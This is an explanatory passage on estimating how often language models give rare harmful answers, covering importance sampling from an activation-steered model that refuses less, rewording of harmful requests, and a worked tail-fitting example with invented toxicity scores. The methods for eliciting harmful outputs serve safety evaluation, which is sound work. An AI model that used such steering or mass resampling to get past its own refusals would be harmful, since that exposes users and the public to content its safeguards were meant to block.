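Angell and colleagues avoid extrapolation for rare answers to a given query. They use importance sampling, which draws from a distribution where the rare event is common and then corrects for the change. By altering the target model's internal activations, they create an unsafe version that refuses less often. They sample answers from this version and weight each harmful one by

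(its probability under the target model) / (its probability under the unsafe version).

The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates the chance that the target model gives a harmful answer. Suppose 100 of 500 sampled answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times more likely under the unsafe version than under the target model. The estimate is then 100/(500 × 2,000), or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 answers sampled directly from the target model would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

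One study tested five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, the answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Estimates from 1,000 importance samples generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples.

The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. It can also fail if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the target model does give. The estimate will then usually be too low, and an occasional sample will have a huge importance weight.

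Rare queries are a separate problem. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 rewrites of each of 309 harmful requests, keeping the meaning and adding no jailbreaks, and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. They then used 30% of the 7,725 rewrites to predict the worst query among the rest. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a probability of at most τ, the estimated chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is

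1 − F(τ)^n.

The predictions were accurate, but this formula doesn't fit a tail. It gives zero for any τ above the highest value in the test, so it can't predict a query worse than those already seen. The test was also easier than a real deployment. If the random split ignored which request each rewrite came from, nearly every request had rewrites in both parts of the split.

Importance sampling can estimate the elicitation probabilities, and a tail fit can then extrapolate from them to rarer queries. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed answer because estimating the chance of any harmful answer took a lot of computation.

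### An analysis of 2,000 scores

Suppose a developer has toxicity probabilities for 2,000 outputs and wants to use the top 30. The numbers below are invented, but the steps apply to real data.

1. **Fix the design before scoring.** The developer samples one answer to each of 2,000 prompts, so that no prompt supplies several of the top scores, and sets k = 30. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* warns that both the Hill estimate and its confidence interval are often sensitive to k.
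2. **Choose a scale without a ceiling.** The developer converts each score s to the odds s/(1 − s), so H(k) is the mean excess of the logits.
3. **Read the top 30 outputs.** If they include broken text, duplicates or several unrelated kinds of failure, a single tail may not describe them. Many scores just below 1 would suggest that the classifier has reached its limit.
4. **Calculate the estimate and its neighbours.** Suppose the 31st-highest logit is −3, a probability of 0.047, and H(30) = 0.60. The developer also reports H(20) = 0.66 and H(50) = 0.55. Chance alone typically separates the last two by about 0.10 here, so the difference of 0.11 is no evidence of a trend.
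5. **Add the exact interval.** For k = 30 it runs from 0.72 to 1.48 times H, or 0.43 to 0.89. It allows for sampling noise but not for bias.
6. **Fit other tails to the same scores.** One alternative is a normal distribution for the logits with the same mean excess above the threshold. Another is the straight line for ψ that Jones and colleagues assume. If the excesses of the logits look roughly exponential, the mean excess of ψ is about 0.225.

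The table shows the toxicity probability that each fit predicts.

| Level | Power law for the odds | 95% interval for that fit | Normal logits | Power law for 1/(−log s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 | 0.28 | 0.18 to 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| One in 20,000 | 0.60 | 0.37 to 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| One in a million | 0.94 | 0.76 to 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The three fits nearly agree at one in 2,000, the edge of the data. At one in a million, the last fit gives a value outside the first fit's confidence interval, because that interval assumes the odds follow a power law. Thirty scores are too few to tell which fit is right, because even if the logits were normal, the data would on average be only about 1.2 times as likely under the normal fit as under the power law for the odds.

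Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the logits lets the shape vary, but the shape estimate has a standard error of about 0.18 when the true shape is zero. With the same mean excess, the one-in-a-million score is 0.31 if the shape is two standard errors below zero and almost exactly 1 if it is two standard errors above.

The estimates disagree more about how often a score exceeds 0.9. The power law for the odds gives about one in 400,000, with an interval from one in 23,000 to one in 11 million. Assuming normal logits gives about one in 13 million, and the power law for 1/(−log s) gives about one in 200 million. The developer should publish all three estimates, since the first and last differ by a factor of about 500.
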